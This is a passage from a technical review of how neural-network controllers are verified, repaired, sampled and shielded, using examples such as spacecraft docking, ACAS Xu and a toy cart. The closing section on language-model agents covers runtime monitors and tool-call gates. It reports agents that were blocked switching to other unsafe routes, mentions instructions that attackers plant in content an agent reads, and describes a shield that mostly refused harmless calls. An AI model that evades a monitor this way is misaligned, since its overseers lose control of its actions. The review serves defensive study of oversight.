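Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that the pole settles upright. Neither the tree nor the network had this property, because a pole that swings without falling also gets a perfect score. They therefore extracted a new tree from a classical controller designed for stability. They proved that the pole settles if all four variables start within 0.03 of the target, again using an approximation of the physics.

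A proof about a decision tree doesn't cover the network it was extracted from, so the tree has to replace the network as the controller. For a simulated running robot, the extracted tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. A tree also needs inputs with a clear meaning. The Pong tree used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, whereas the network used the screen's pixels.

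### Verifying and repairing controllers on a finite grid

Bak and Tran rounded the ACAS Xu network's inputs to a grid, so one run of the network gave the action for a whole cell. This let them search backwards from collisions. A verifier for such a controller doesn't have to bound the network's outputs and needs to over-approximate only the plant model.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) starts with controllers that have a grid built in. These "differentiable weightless controllers" learn by gradient descent, like ordinary networks, but the finished controller is a digital circuit made of small lookup tables. According to earlier work the paper cites, they perform about as well as ordinary networks, even on difficult tasks such as controlling a simulated humanoid.

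The paper introduces ReachECO, a method that verifies such a controller and repairs it if verification fails. The repair is difficult because the correction may have to come several steps before the crash, as with the cart that coasted at 4 m and 3 m/s. ReachECO finds such corrections as follows:

1. Compute the boxes of states that the system can reach at each step, as in ordinary forward reachability.
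2. If a box could lead to an unsafe state, look for another action that keeps every state in the box safe.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer. Repeat as often as necessary.
4. Choose one action for each cell so that all the corrections found so far work together, with as little change to the controller as possible.
5. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

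The process ends when the reachable set stops growing, which proves safety for unlimited time, or after a chosen number of steps. If ReachECO can't find a safe choice of actions even at the first step, it returns "unknown". Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always terminates and never certifies an unsafe controller. It also finds a repair if one exists, as long as the search includes the necessary actions and the over-approximations don't make the repair look unsafe.

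| Benchmark | Controllers | Time per controller | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 | 19 s on average | 13% on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 15 to 65 min | 0, 5 and 3,309 |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 | 42 s | 39 |

ReachECO certified all nine controllers. The cruise control proofs have no time limit and cover about 96% of the states in which the cars are approaching each other and braking can still prevent a crash. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining the same controllers on failures that a verifier had found also produced certified controllers, but it changed the action in 97% of cells. Another retraining method, which had no information about the states where a crash is already unavoidable, never produced a controller that was safe in every test.

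Spacecraft docking is the four-variable problem that no tool in the previous section's comparison could solve over 40 steps. ReachECO started from a larger region than the competition uses and followed the spacecraft for more than 850 steps, until it docked. Before repair, one of the three controllers was unsafe in 24% of test runs from that region. The repair changed less than 0.001% of its cells. However, Kresse and colleagues trained these grid controllers themselves, and the competition's original network remains unverified.

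The car had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO then made the proof possible by changing cells, some of which the test runs had almost never entered. Those cells may have contained rare failures, or the over-approximation may have caused a false alarm.

The main limitation is state explosion, and all three benchmarks have few variables. The team also had to tailor the over-approximation of the plant to each benchmark.

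### Reducing camera images to a few variables

A camera image has thousands of pixels, far too many for a grid. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) reduce the number of inputs with an autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder network reconstructs the image from them.

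The method, SEVIN, starts with images from a driving simulator and the control action for each. After training the autoencoder on the images, it groups the compressed images by action and encloses each group in a region with flat sides. It then connects the decoder to the controller, forming a network that generates an image from the latent variables and outputs a steering action. The verifier α,β-CROWN can check, for example, whether every point in the "left turn" region makes the controller steer left. Parameshwaran and Wang repeat the process with brightened or darkened, rotated, shifted or blurred images to cover poorer conditions.

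As with the aircraft taxiing benchmark, the resulting proof covers only generated images, not everything a camera might record. If the decoder never generates an image with a plastic bag covering half the lens, the proof can succeed even if the controller would turn the wrong way when that happens. Even in ordinary traffic, a reconstruction differs slightly from the original, and the controller may react to the difference. A verifier could allow every pixel to vary a little, but it would then have to handle thousands of inputs again. Verification may also fail because some points in a region produce images that no camera would record, and such a failure may not matter.

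SEVIN also checks only single decisions. Parameshwaran and Wang contrast it with earlier work that combined an image generator with a plant model to check the closed loop. Without a plant model, SEVIN can show that the car steers left in a left turn, but not that it stays on the road.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Forward reachability follows the system step by step, and its errors accumulate. A certificate is a function of the state that lets a verifier prove a property of the whole run by checking conditions on single steps, without following the system forward.

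A barrier function $h$ proves that the system never enters an unsafe state. It has to satisfy these conditions:

- $h$ is positive in every initial state.
- $h$ is zero or negative in every unsafe state.
- If $h$ is positive in one state, it is also positive in the next.

The value starts positive and stays positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that the system approaches a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Li and colleagues require it to fall by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$:

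$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$$

The controller that sets the cart's speed to half its distance from the wall is a one-dimensional example. Forward analysis raised a false alarm about it after two seconds. Suppose a network has learned this rule imperfectly, so that its output $u(d)$ at distance $d$ is between $0.4d$ and $0.6d$. After one second, the distance is $d - u(d)$, which is also between $0.4d$ and $0.6d$.

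The distance can serve as the barrier function, $h(d) = d$. The cart starts 4 to 6 m away, where $h$ is positive, and $h$ is zero at the wall. If the distance $d$ is positive now, it will be at least $0.4d$ a second later, so it stays positive and the cart never hits the wall.

The distance is also a Lyapunov function with the wall as the target. Each second it falls from $d$ to at most $0.6d$, so $\kappa$ is 0.4. A cart that starts 6 m from the wall is within 10 cm of it after nine seconds, because $6 \times 0.6^9$ is about 0.06 m.

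To establish this for a real network, a verifier has to check that $d - u(d)$ is positive at every distance up to 6 m. It also has to check that the cart never reverses, because a reversing cart could leave that range. Close to the wall, the margin shrinks towards zero and any looseness in the bounds makes the check fail, so engineers often exclude a small area around the target or allow a small tolerance.

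If the plant changes continuously, the condition concerns the rate of change instead of the next state. Li and colleagues use

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $f$ gives the plant's motion under the controller's action and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. It may be negative, but $h$ has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never crosses zero.

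For most systems, nobody can guess a suitable function as easily as for the cart. A common solution is to train a second network as the certificate. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, describe this approach for spacecraft docking, where the spacecraft has to reach the dock without exceeding a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. Their certificate $V$ covers both requirements:

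- $V$ is at most $\beta$ in every initial state.
- $V$ is at least $\alpha$ in every unsafe state, where $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$.
- Outside the goal, whenever $V$ is at most $\beta$, the next step lowers it by at least $\varepsilon$.
- $V$ is never below some number $\gamma$.

The spacecraft starts with a value of at most $\beta$, and until it reaches the goal the value can only fall, so the value never reaches $\alpha$. Because the value can't fall forever, the spacecraft reaches the goal within $(\beta-\gamma)/\varepsilon$ steps. If $\beta$ is 10, $\gamma$ is 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, that is at most 100 steps.

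The team trains the controller and the certificate together and checks the conditions with Marabou. They add any counterexample it finds to the training data and retrain until no counterexamples remain. This worked for the docking problem, although three methods based on reachability had failed. In one of them, Mandal and colleagues divided the states into cells and recorded which cells the spacecraft could reach from each. Some paths through the cells formed loops, so they couldn't rule out that the spacecraft circles forever. Dividing the cells further only produced longer loops.

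### VerSAILLE and control envelopes

A learned certificate applies to one controller, so after retraining, the engineer has to check the conditions again and may need a new certificate. VerSAILLE, the method behind Teuber and colleagues' full-range specifications, instead starts with a control envelope, a rule that specifies the safe actions in each state. Once someone has proved that every controller that obeys the rule is safe, a verifier only has to check that each new network obeys it.

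The cart has a simple envelope. Braking from a speed of $v$ m/s takes it $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ metres before it stops. If it starts braking now, the distance left between the cart and the wall will be

$$m = d - \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

A second of braking leaves $m$ unchanged, because the formula already assumes the cart will brake. A second of coasting lowers $m$ by $v$. The envelope therefore always allows braking but allows coasting only if $m$ is greater than $v$. A cart that starts with a positive $m$ and obeys this rule never hits the wall, so $m$ is a barrier function for every controller inside the envelope. At 2 m/s, the rule allows coasting beyond 3 m, which is what the earlier hand-written controller does. At 3 m/s, it allows coasting only beyond 6 m, which explains why that controller crashes at this speed.

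VerSAILLE has three steps:

1. Prove that the envelope is safe for unlimited time, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, or take such a proof from the literature.
2. Derive a specification for single decisions from the envelope. For the cart, braking must score higher than coasting whenever $m$ is positive but no greater than $v$.
3. Use a network verifier to check the specification in every state that the envelope's proof covers.

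Teuber and colleagues applied this to a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The system uses a separate network for each previous advisory, and each network has 270 ReLU units. Other researchers had already proved an envelope for this problem. The check covered eight networks, in cases where the other aircraft was flying level and a possible collision was 6 to 40 seconds away.

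Two of the networks passed, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". Their advisories never lead to a collision within this scenario, however long it lasts, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six networks were unsafe. For each, the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list every region of counterexamples, and it found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. In one counterexample, the system has told the pilot to climb, then reverses its advice to a rapid descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

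The two proofs have important gaps. The analysis ignores "clear of conflict" advisories, so a network could pass even if it gave that advisory when there was danger. A partial check with climbing or descending intruders also found counterexamples for both networks. Each new advisory switches control to another network, so the whole system could be unsafe even if these two networks were safe.

VerSAILLE can only be used where somebody has found an envelope and proved it safe. An envelope may also forbid harmless actions, so a good controller could fail the check.

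### Training controllers that are easier to verify

Engineers can also make verification easier by changing how they train the controller. Mandal and colleagues tried k-induction on an existing docking network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The checks were slow and produced counterexamples in many regions. In one counterexample, the spacecraft flew steadily away from the dock for many steps before turning around.

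The team then trained a network with 20 units per layer and replaced its activation functions with ReLUs, which most verifiers support. They removed the inputs for the current speed and the speed limit, because reacting to these could cause irregular paths. They also changed the reward to measure distance as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, which is easier for a verifier to handle than the straight-line distance. Finally, they cut the maximum starting distance in training from 150 m to 5 m. The new controller flew almost straight to the dock.

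K-induction then succeeded in all 71 regions of states that the team had defined. It proved that from any of these states, either the distance or the speed falls below its starting value within 12 steps. Since the speed can't keep falling forever, the spacecraft must eventually move closer to the dock. This doesn't prove that it arrives, because the team would also have to show that it keeps getting closer once it starts to approach. They left that for future work.

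Other methods use the verifier during training. Adding counterexamples to the training data corrects individual failures, but Li and colleagues warn that the resulting model may still be hard to verify, so they recommend certified training. For each region of states, the verifier α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin by which the required condition holds. This bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so training can raise it by gradient ascent. If the bound for some region stays negative, the program splits the region, as branch-and-bound does during verification. For a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, certified training produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

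Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, apply the same idea to reachability. Their training penalises controllers whose computed reachable sets are large. It starts with short runs and small disturbances and gradually increases both. The method is meant to avoid repeatedly training a controller, failing to verify it and training it again.

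The penalty competes with the original objective, so a controller may become easier to verify but perform worse. The engineer still has to verify the finished network, because training can end before the bound is positive in every region.

### Whether the difficulty only moves elsewhere

One can object that these methods just move the difficulty into the certificate or the abstraction. Kresse and colleagues make this point about certificates, which avoid reasoning about long runs but require someone to find a suitable function and then check it. Every safe system has a barrier function that assigns 1 to each reachable state and −1 to all others, but computing it requires computing the reachable states, which is the original problem.

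Experiments by Kresse and colleagues show that much of the difficulty can lie in identifying the states from which a crash is unavoidable. On a smaller version of the cruise control task, ReachECO took an average of 3 seconds per controller when it was given these states in advance, and 163 seconds when it was not given them and did not learn about them along the way.

Finding a certificate and checking it are different tasks, and only the check has to be rigorous. An engineer can find the certificate by training, trial and error or guesswork, because a wrong one will fail the check. The check involves only one step of the system, however long the system will run. The work that goes into an envelope is also spread over many controllers. Teuber and colleagues used the same envelope for all eight networks and could use it again after retraining them.

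The check is still difficult because it has to cover a large region of states at once, and each added variable makes this harder. It also remains NP-complete for ReLU networks, and a learned certificate gives the verifier a second network to analyse.

The objection is more serious when the difficulty moves somewhere the proof doesn't cover. A decision tree or a grid controller is the controller that runs, so ordinary tests will reveal any loss of quality, and that loss doesn't weaken the guarantee. SEVIN's decoder, by contrast, is not part of the car. The proof applies to the road only if the camera's images are sufficiently similar to the decoder's, and nobody has proved that they are. The same is true of the linear physics in the cart-pole proof. An engineer can measure how closely the decoder reproduces images from recorded drives, but this gives evidence about those drives, not about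 every image the camera might record.

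## Evidence short of a complete check

When a controller is too large for a verifier and simplifying it would make it less useful, an engineer can run it on a sample of states and use the results to put an upper bound on how often it could break its specification in the rest. Another option is to check each action just before it takes effect, without verifying the controller itself.

### Measuring how much of a region violates a property

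When a property fails, a verifier usually returns a single counterexample, which doesn't show whether the fault is minor or widespread. Suppose one network for the cart breaks the braking rule by coasting between 2.72 m and 2.77 m from the wall, and another breaks it by coasting at every distance up to 3 m. The violation rate, the share of the stated region in which the controller breaks the property, is about 1.7% for the first network (0.05 m out of 3 m) and 100% for the second. The safe rate is the share in which the controller complies. Corsi and colleagues introduced both measures in 2020, in the paper that proposed comparing a network's outputs with each other.

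Their tool estimates the range of each output from a few sampled states instead of computing guaranteed bounds. On the network for which the verifier Neurify gave a range 1,200 times too wide, the sampled range was about 30% too narrow. A range that is too narrow can hide a violation, so the result is only an estimate. On three ACAS Xu properties, however, the tool's safe rate was within 1% of Neurify's, and the tool ran much faster.

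Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, show how to compute the violation rate exactly. Their program uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains a violating state and whether it contains a compliant one. If the region has no violating state, its violation rate is 0%, and if it has no compliant state, the rate is 100%. Otherwise the program halves the region and repeats both checks on each half. This took more than three hours on small networks with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours with five inputs.

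Counting the violations is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp P"). An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the corresponding #P problem is to count the solutions. Counting is at least as hard, because the count also shows whether any exist. The proof reuses the translation of 3-SAT into a network. In the version with the cart's two actions, braking fails to outscore coasting only at inputs that encode a satisfying assignment, with exactly one input for each assignment. A method for counting the violations could therefore count the solutions of any 3-SAT problem. Listing all the violating states is #P-hard too, because one could then count them.

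The same paper offers an approximate method, CountingProVe, which repeatedly splits the region and keeps a random half, then counts the violations in the small piece that remains and scales the count back up. On one of the ACAS Xu networks that fail property 2, the method took four hours to find, with 99% confidence, that the violation rate is between 2.35% and 5.22%.

Plain sampling gives a better estimate with far less computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 independent samples are enough to estimate any rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many inputs the network has. A computer can run an ACAS Xu network that many times in about a second.

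### Finding where the violations are

An engineer can't tell from a rate which states to avoid or to include in further training, so enumeration methods describe the violating set as a collection of boxes. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares several of these methods, using results from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025).

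That paper introduced RF-ProVe, a method based on sampling. It runs the network on 20,000 random states and trains many small decision trees to predict where the network has the property. Each path through a tree corresponds to a box. If a box contains too few samples, RF-ProVe draws more, and it keeps the box only if every sample in it has the property. PREMAP, an earlier method, uses guaranteed bounds instead, so its boxes contain no errors.

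| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | Exact | 100% | 0% | 131 | 6,352 s |
| | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 15 | 12.8 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 | 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 66 | 32 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 22 | 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 97 | 85 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 42 | 59 s |
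| Aircraft rejoining a formation | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 1,002 | 656 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 136 | 66 s |

Coverage is the share of the target set that the boxes contain, not the share of the whole input region. Error is the share of the boxes' volume that lies outside the target set. In these tests, the target sets are the states in which a particular action scores highest, although the survey describes them as unsafe.

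RF-ProVe was about 20,000 times as fast as the exact method on collision avoidance, but this ratio overstates how much longer it takes to get a certain result. The exact method found the entire set, while RF-ProVe and PREMAP aimed for only 90% of it, and PREMAP reached that target without any error in 13 seconds. Sampling has a clearer advantage on the rejoin task, where PREMAP stopped short of the 90% target after 11 minutes.

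An incomplete list of violating states can guide retraining, but treating every state outside the listed boxes as safe is risky. If the boxes cover 90% of the violating states, the other 10% are outside them.

### Robots with similar success and different safety

Reward and success rate are poor substitutes for these measures. Corsi and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to reach targets without a map and tracked its safe rate on rules such as turning right when there are obstacles ahead and close on the left. Late in training, the safe rate fell as the robot started taking shorter paths closer to obstacles, although the success rate stayed high. The safe rate had also been high at the beginning, when the robot hardly moved, so a high safe rate alone doesn't mean a controller is good.

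Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) carried out a larger study of the same kind of robot in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*. They trained 780 policies with three algorithms and kept only those that succeeded in at least 96% of training runs. Each network had nine inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units, and was small enough for the verifier Marabou to check single decisions in seconds. Three properties forbade driving into an obstacle when another direction was free, and three more forbade turning on the spot forever.

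Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. All 260 policies trained with the DDQN algorithm had collision violations, compared with 236 of the 260 trained with PPO. Of the two policies that passed every check, one needed twice as much clear space as the other before it would move forward. The team confirmed on a real robot that policies with violations behaved badly.

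They also tried gradient attacks, which search for violations by repeatedly adjusting an input in the direction that makes the forbidden action more likely. These attacks found 1,421 collision violations, compared with the 2,126 Marabou had found, so an attack that finds no violation is weak evidence of safety.

Since 96% of the policies failed the collision properties, violation rates would be more useful for ranking them than a pass-or-fail check.

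### What a clean sample supports

Suppose an engineer tests $n$ states, drawn independently at random from the region, and finds no violation. If the violation rate were $p$ or more, each test would pass with a probability of at most $1-p$, and all $n$ would pass with a probability of at most $(1-p)^n$. The sample supports a rate below $p$ with confidence $1-d$ if this probability is no greater than $d$:

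$$(1-p)^n \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln d}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.001$ and 99% confidence ($d = 0.01$), the engineer needs 4,603 samples. RF-ProVe uses the same formula to test its boxes. It allows a 0.5% error with 99.9% confidence, which requires 1,379 samples per box.

The number of samples required doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, so sampling avoids state explosion. However, it grows in proportion to $1/p$. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes 4.6 million clean samples, and one in a billion takes 4.6 billion. No number of samples supports a rate of exactly zero in a continuous region.

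The confidence level describes how reliable the test is. A controller with a violation rate of 0.1% or more has at most a 1% chance of passing. An engineer who tests a hundred such controllers may well see one pass, so a clean result is weaker evidence if the engineer chose the controller because of it. Testing the chosen controller again on new samples solves this problem.

Passing a small number of random tests is weak evidence that a controller is safe. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 policies to steer an agent past obstacles in a simulation called Particle World. The five best had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found violations in all five. By the formula above, 100 trials without a collision show only that the collision rate is below 4.5%, with 99% confidence. In another test,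 the five policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. Even at 0.62% per trial, a policy would complete 100 trials without a collision more than half the time.

A low rate per step can also add up to a high risk over time. If each step has a 0.001 chance of a violation and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

To keep this risk below 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.00001, which takes about 458,000 clean samples to support.

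The steps in a real run are rarely independent, because each state depends on the one before. An engineer can avoid assuming independence between steps by sampling whole runs. If 459 independent runs of 1,000 steps contain no violation, the engineer can be 99% confident that the chance of a violation per run is below 1%, however the steps within a run affect one another. This takes about the same number of steps as before. If the runs come from a simulator, the result applies to the real system only as far as the simulator is accurate.

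### Why a share of the region is not a probability in operation

The faulty network makes the cart coast between 2.72 m and 2.77 m, which is 1.7% of the region, so the violation rate is 1.7% wherever the runs start. Suppose the cart correctly coasts beyond 3 m and every run starts 6.75 m from the wall at 2 m/s. In every run, the cart coasts to 4.75 m and then to 2.75 m, where it coasts again and crashes. If every run starts at 7 m instead, the cart passes through 5 m and 3 m, brakes in time and never crashes.

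A violation rate weights every part of the region equally, but a controller in operation visits some states constantly and others never. For this reason, Corsi and colleagues warn that their rates "do not measure the true probability" of a violation. The rate also depends on where someone draws the region's borders. Adding states where the controller is always right lowers the rate without making the controller safer.

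Samples from recorded operation can be used to estimate the probability of a violation in operation, as long as conditions stay the same, but they contain few emergencies. A year of flight records may include no near-collisions, so it provides little evidence of what a collision-avoidance system would do in one. An engineer can estimate separately how often emergencies occur and how often the controller fails in them, then multiply the two. The second estimate still requires a realistic mix of emergencies. These methods don't help against an attacker, who can look for the violating states and bring them about on purpose.

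### Runtime monitors and shields

A runtime monitor checks a controller's actions while it runs and raises an alarm if one breaks a rule. A shield replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one before it takes effect. Both check only the current state and the action about to be taken, so neither has to predict what the network would do in other states, and the network's size hardly affects them.

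The cart's control envelope could serve as a shield. The envelope excludes coasting at 4 m and 3 m/s, so if the network outputs "coast" there, the shield brakes instead.

A simpler shield might forbid only actions that would make the cart hit the wall within the next second. It would let the cart coast at 4 m, after which a crash is unavoidable. A shield that checks one action at a time can protect a whole run only if its rule guarantees that a safe action will also be available at the next step. A control envelope proved safe is such a rule.

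A shield therefore needs three things:

- **A correct specification.** The shield enforces the rule as written. If the rule omits a danger, or the plant model behind it is wrong, the shield will let unsafe actions through.
- **A safe fallback.** The cart can always brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a robot that halts in a busy corridor may cause an accident. Even a safe replacement may be a poor choice for the task. A robot whose shield keeps overruling it may never reach its target.
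- **Enough time.** The shield has to finish before the action is due. In Particle World, Corsi and colleagues found that a shield eliminated collisions but made the computation 31 to 40 times as long, although it changed only 5–11% of the actions.

### Verification-guided shielding

Much of that computation is unnecessary, because the shield also checks actions in states where the network is always right. Corsi and colleagues identify these states in advance and switch the shield off there:

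1. A sampling method divides the state space into regions and marks those in which it finds no violation.
2. Marabou tries to prove that each marked region is safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region loses its mark.
3. A clustering program merges the unmarked regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World, into a smaller number of larger ones. These may include some safe states, which costs time but not safety.
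4. During operation, the shield is active only when the current state is in one of the merged regions.

This avoids the danger of an incomplete list of violating states, because the shield stays on wherever nobody has proved the network safe. The team tested the method on five policies in Particle World and five for a robot that navigates without a map.

| | Particle World | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
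| Share of steps with the shield active | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Computing time with the shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Computing time with guided shielding | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Evidence for the regions without a shield | Proof | Sampling only |

(The computing times are relative to running the policy without a shield.)

The proofs for Particle World took about two hours per policy on a computing cluster. For the navigation robot, which had the better speed figures, the team skipped the proofs to save time, so the regions without a shield may contain violations that the samples missed.

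The method must also analyse the network region by region, so it works only on the kinds of network that verifiers can handle. An ordinary shield has no such limit, but Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with discrete states.

### Agents with open-ended states and actions

A language model working as an agent reads text and acts through tools, such as those for sending emails, editing files or transferring money. Its state includes everything it has read and done so far. Model checkers have verified language models on tasks with a few hundred states, but nobody can list the states of an agent with internet access, or even bound them. The agent also works out its plan as it goes. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, concludes that verification would have to cover a generator of policies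 instead of a single policy. Foster recommends enforcing the most important rules outside the model, in a mechanism small enough to verify, which is how a shield works.

For an agent that reads text, a violation rate over all possible texts has no practical meaning, but the sampling bound still applies. If the agent completes 4,603 tasks, drawn independently from some collection, without breaking a rule, its violation rate on that collection is below 0.1% with 99% confidence. The bound doesn't cover the other tasks users will give it or the instructions attackers will plant in the web pages and emails it reads. It also depends on someone judging correctly whether each run broke the rule.

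Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a gate that approves or blocks each tool call can enforce only safety properties, not liveness properties. For an assistant that handles email and payments, such a gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient by keeping a running total, but it can't enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The gate has to decide on the payment before the confirmation happens, and blocking the payment would also stop an agent that was going to confirm it.

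A third rule forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. No simple program can tell reliably whether a text contains personal information, so the gate has to rely on a fallible judge, such as another model. For a given judge, missing fewer violations means blocking more harmless emails, and a strict limit on misses may require blocking every email.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray shows that records of an agent running without a gate may not reveal how it would behave with one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one that tested agents carrying out transactions. The monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still finished under 5% of their tasks safely and correctly, because they switched to other unsafe routes. When a tool call is refused, the agent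 has to find its own alternative, unlike the cart, whose shield always has a safe action to substitute.

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on such agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Specifications are another weakness, since on one benchmark language models correctly translated only 25–34% of written requirements into a formal planning language. The evidence is limited, and the reviewers give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

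Later results are mixed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested runtime gates on the tau2-bench benchmark and found no significant effect. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that a shield refused an average of 4.6 tool calls in ordinary runs, but only 2.4 in runs where an attacker had planted instructions. Most refusals therefore blocked harmless work, although there were only 12 runs of each kind.

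A monitor also depends on what the system records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that this matters as much as how expressive the specification language is. For example, a monitor can't enforce a rule against emailing confidential data if the log contains the email but not the source of its text.
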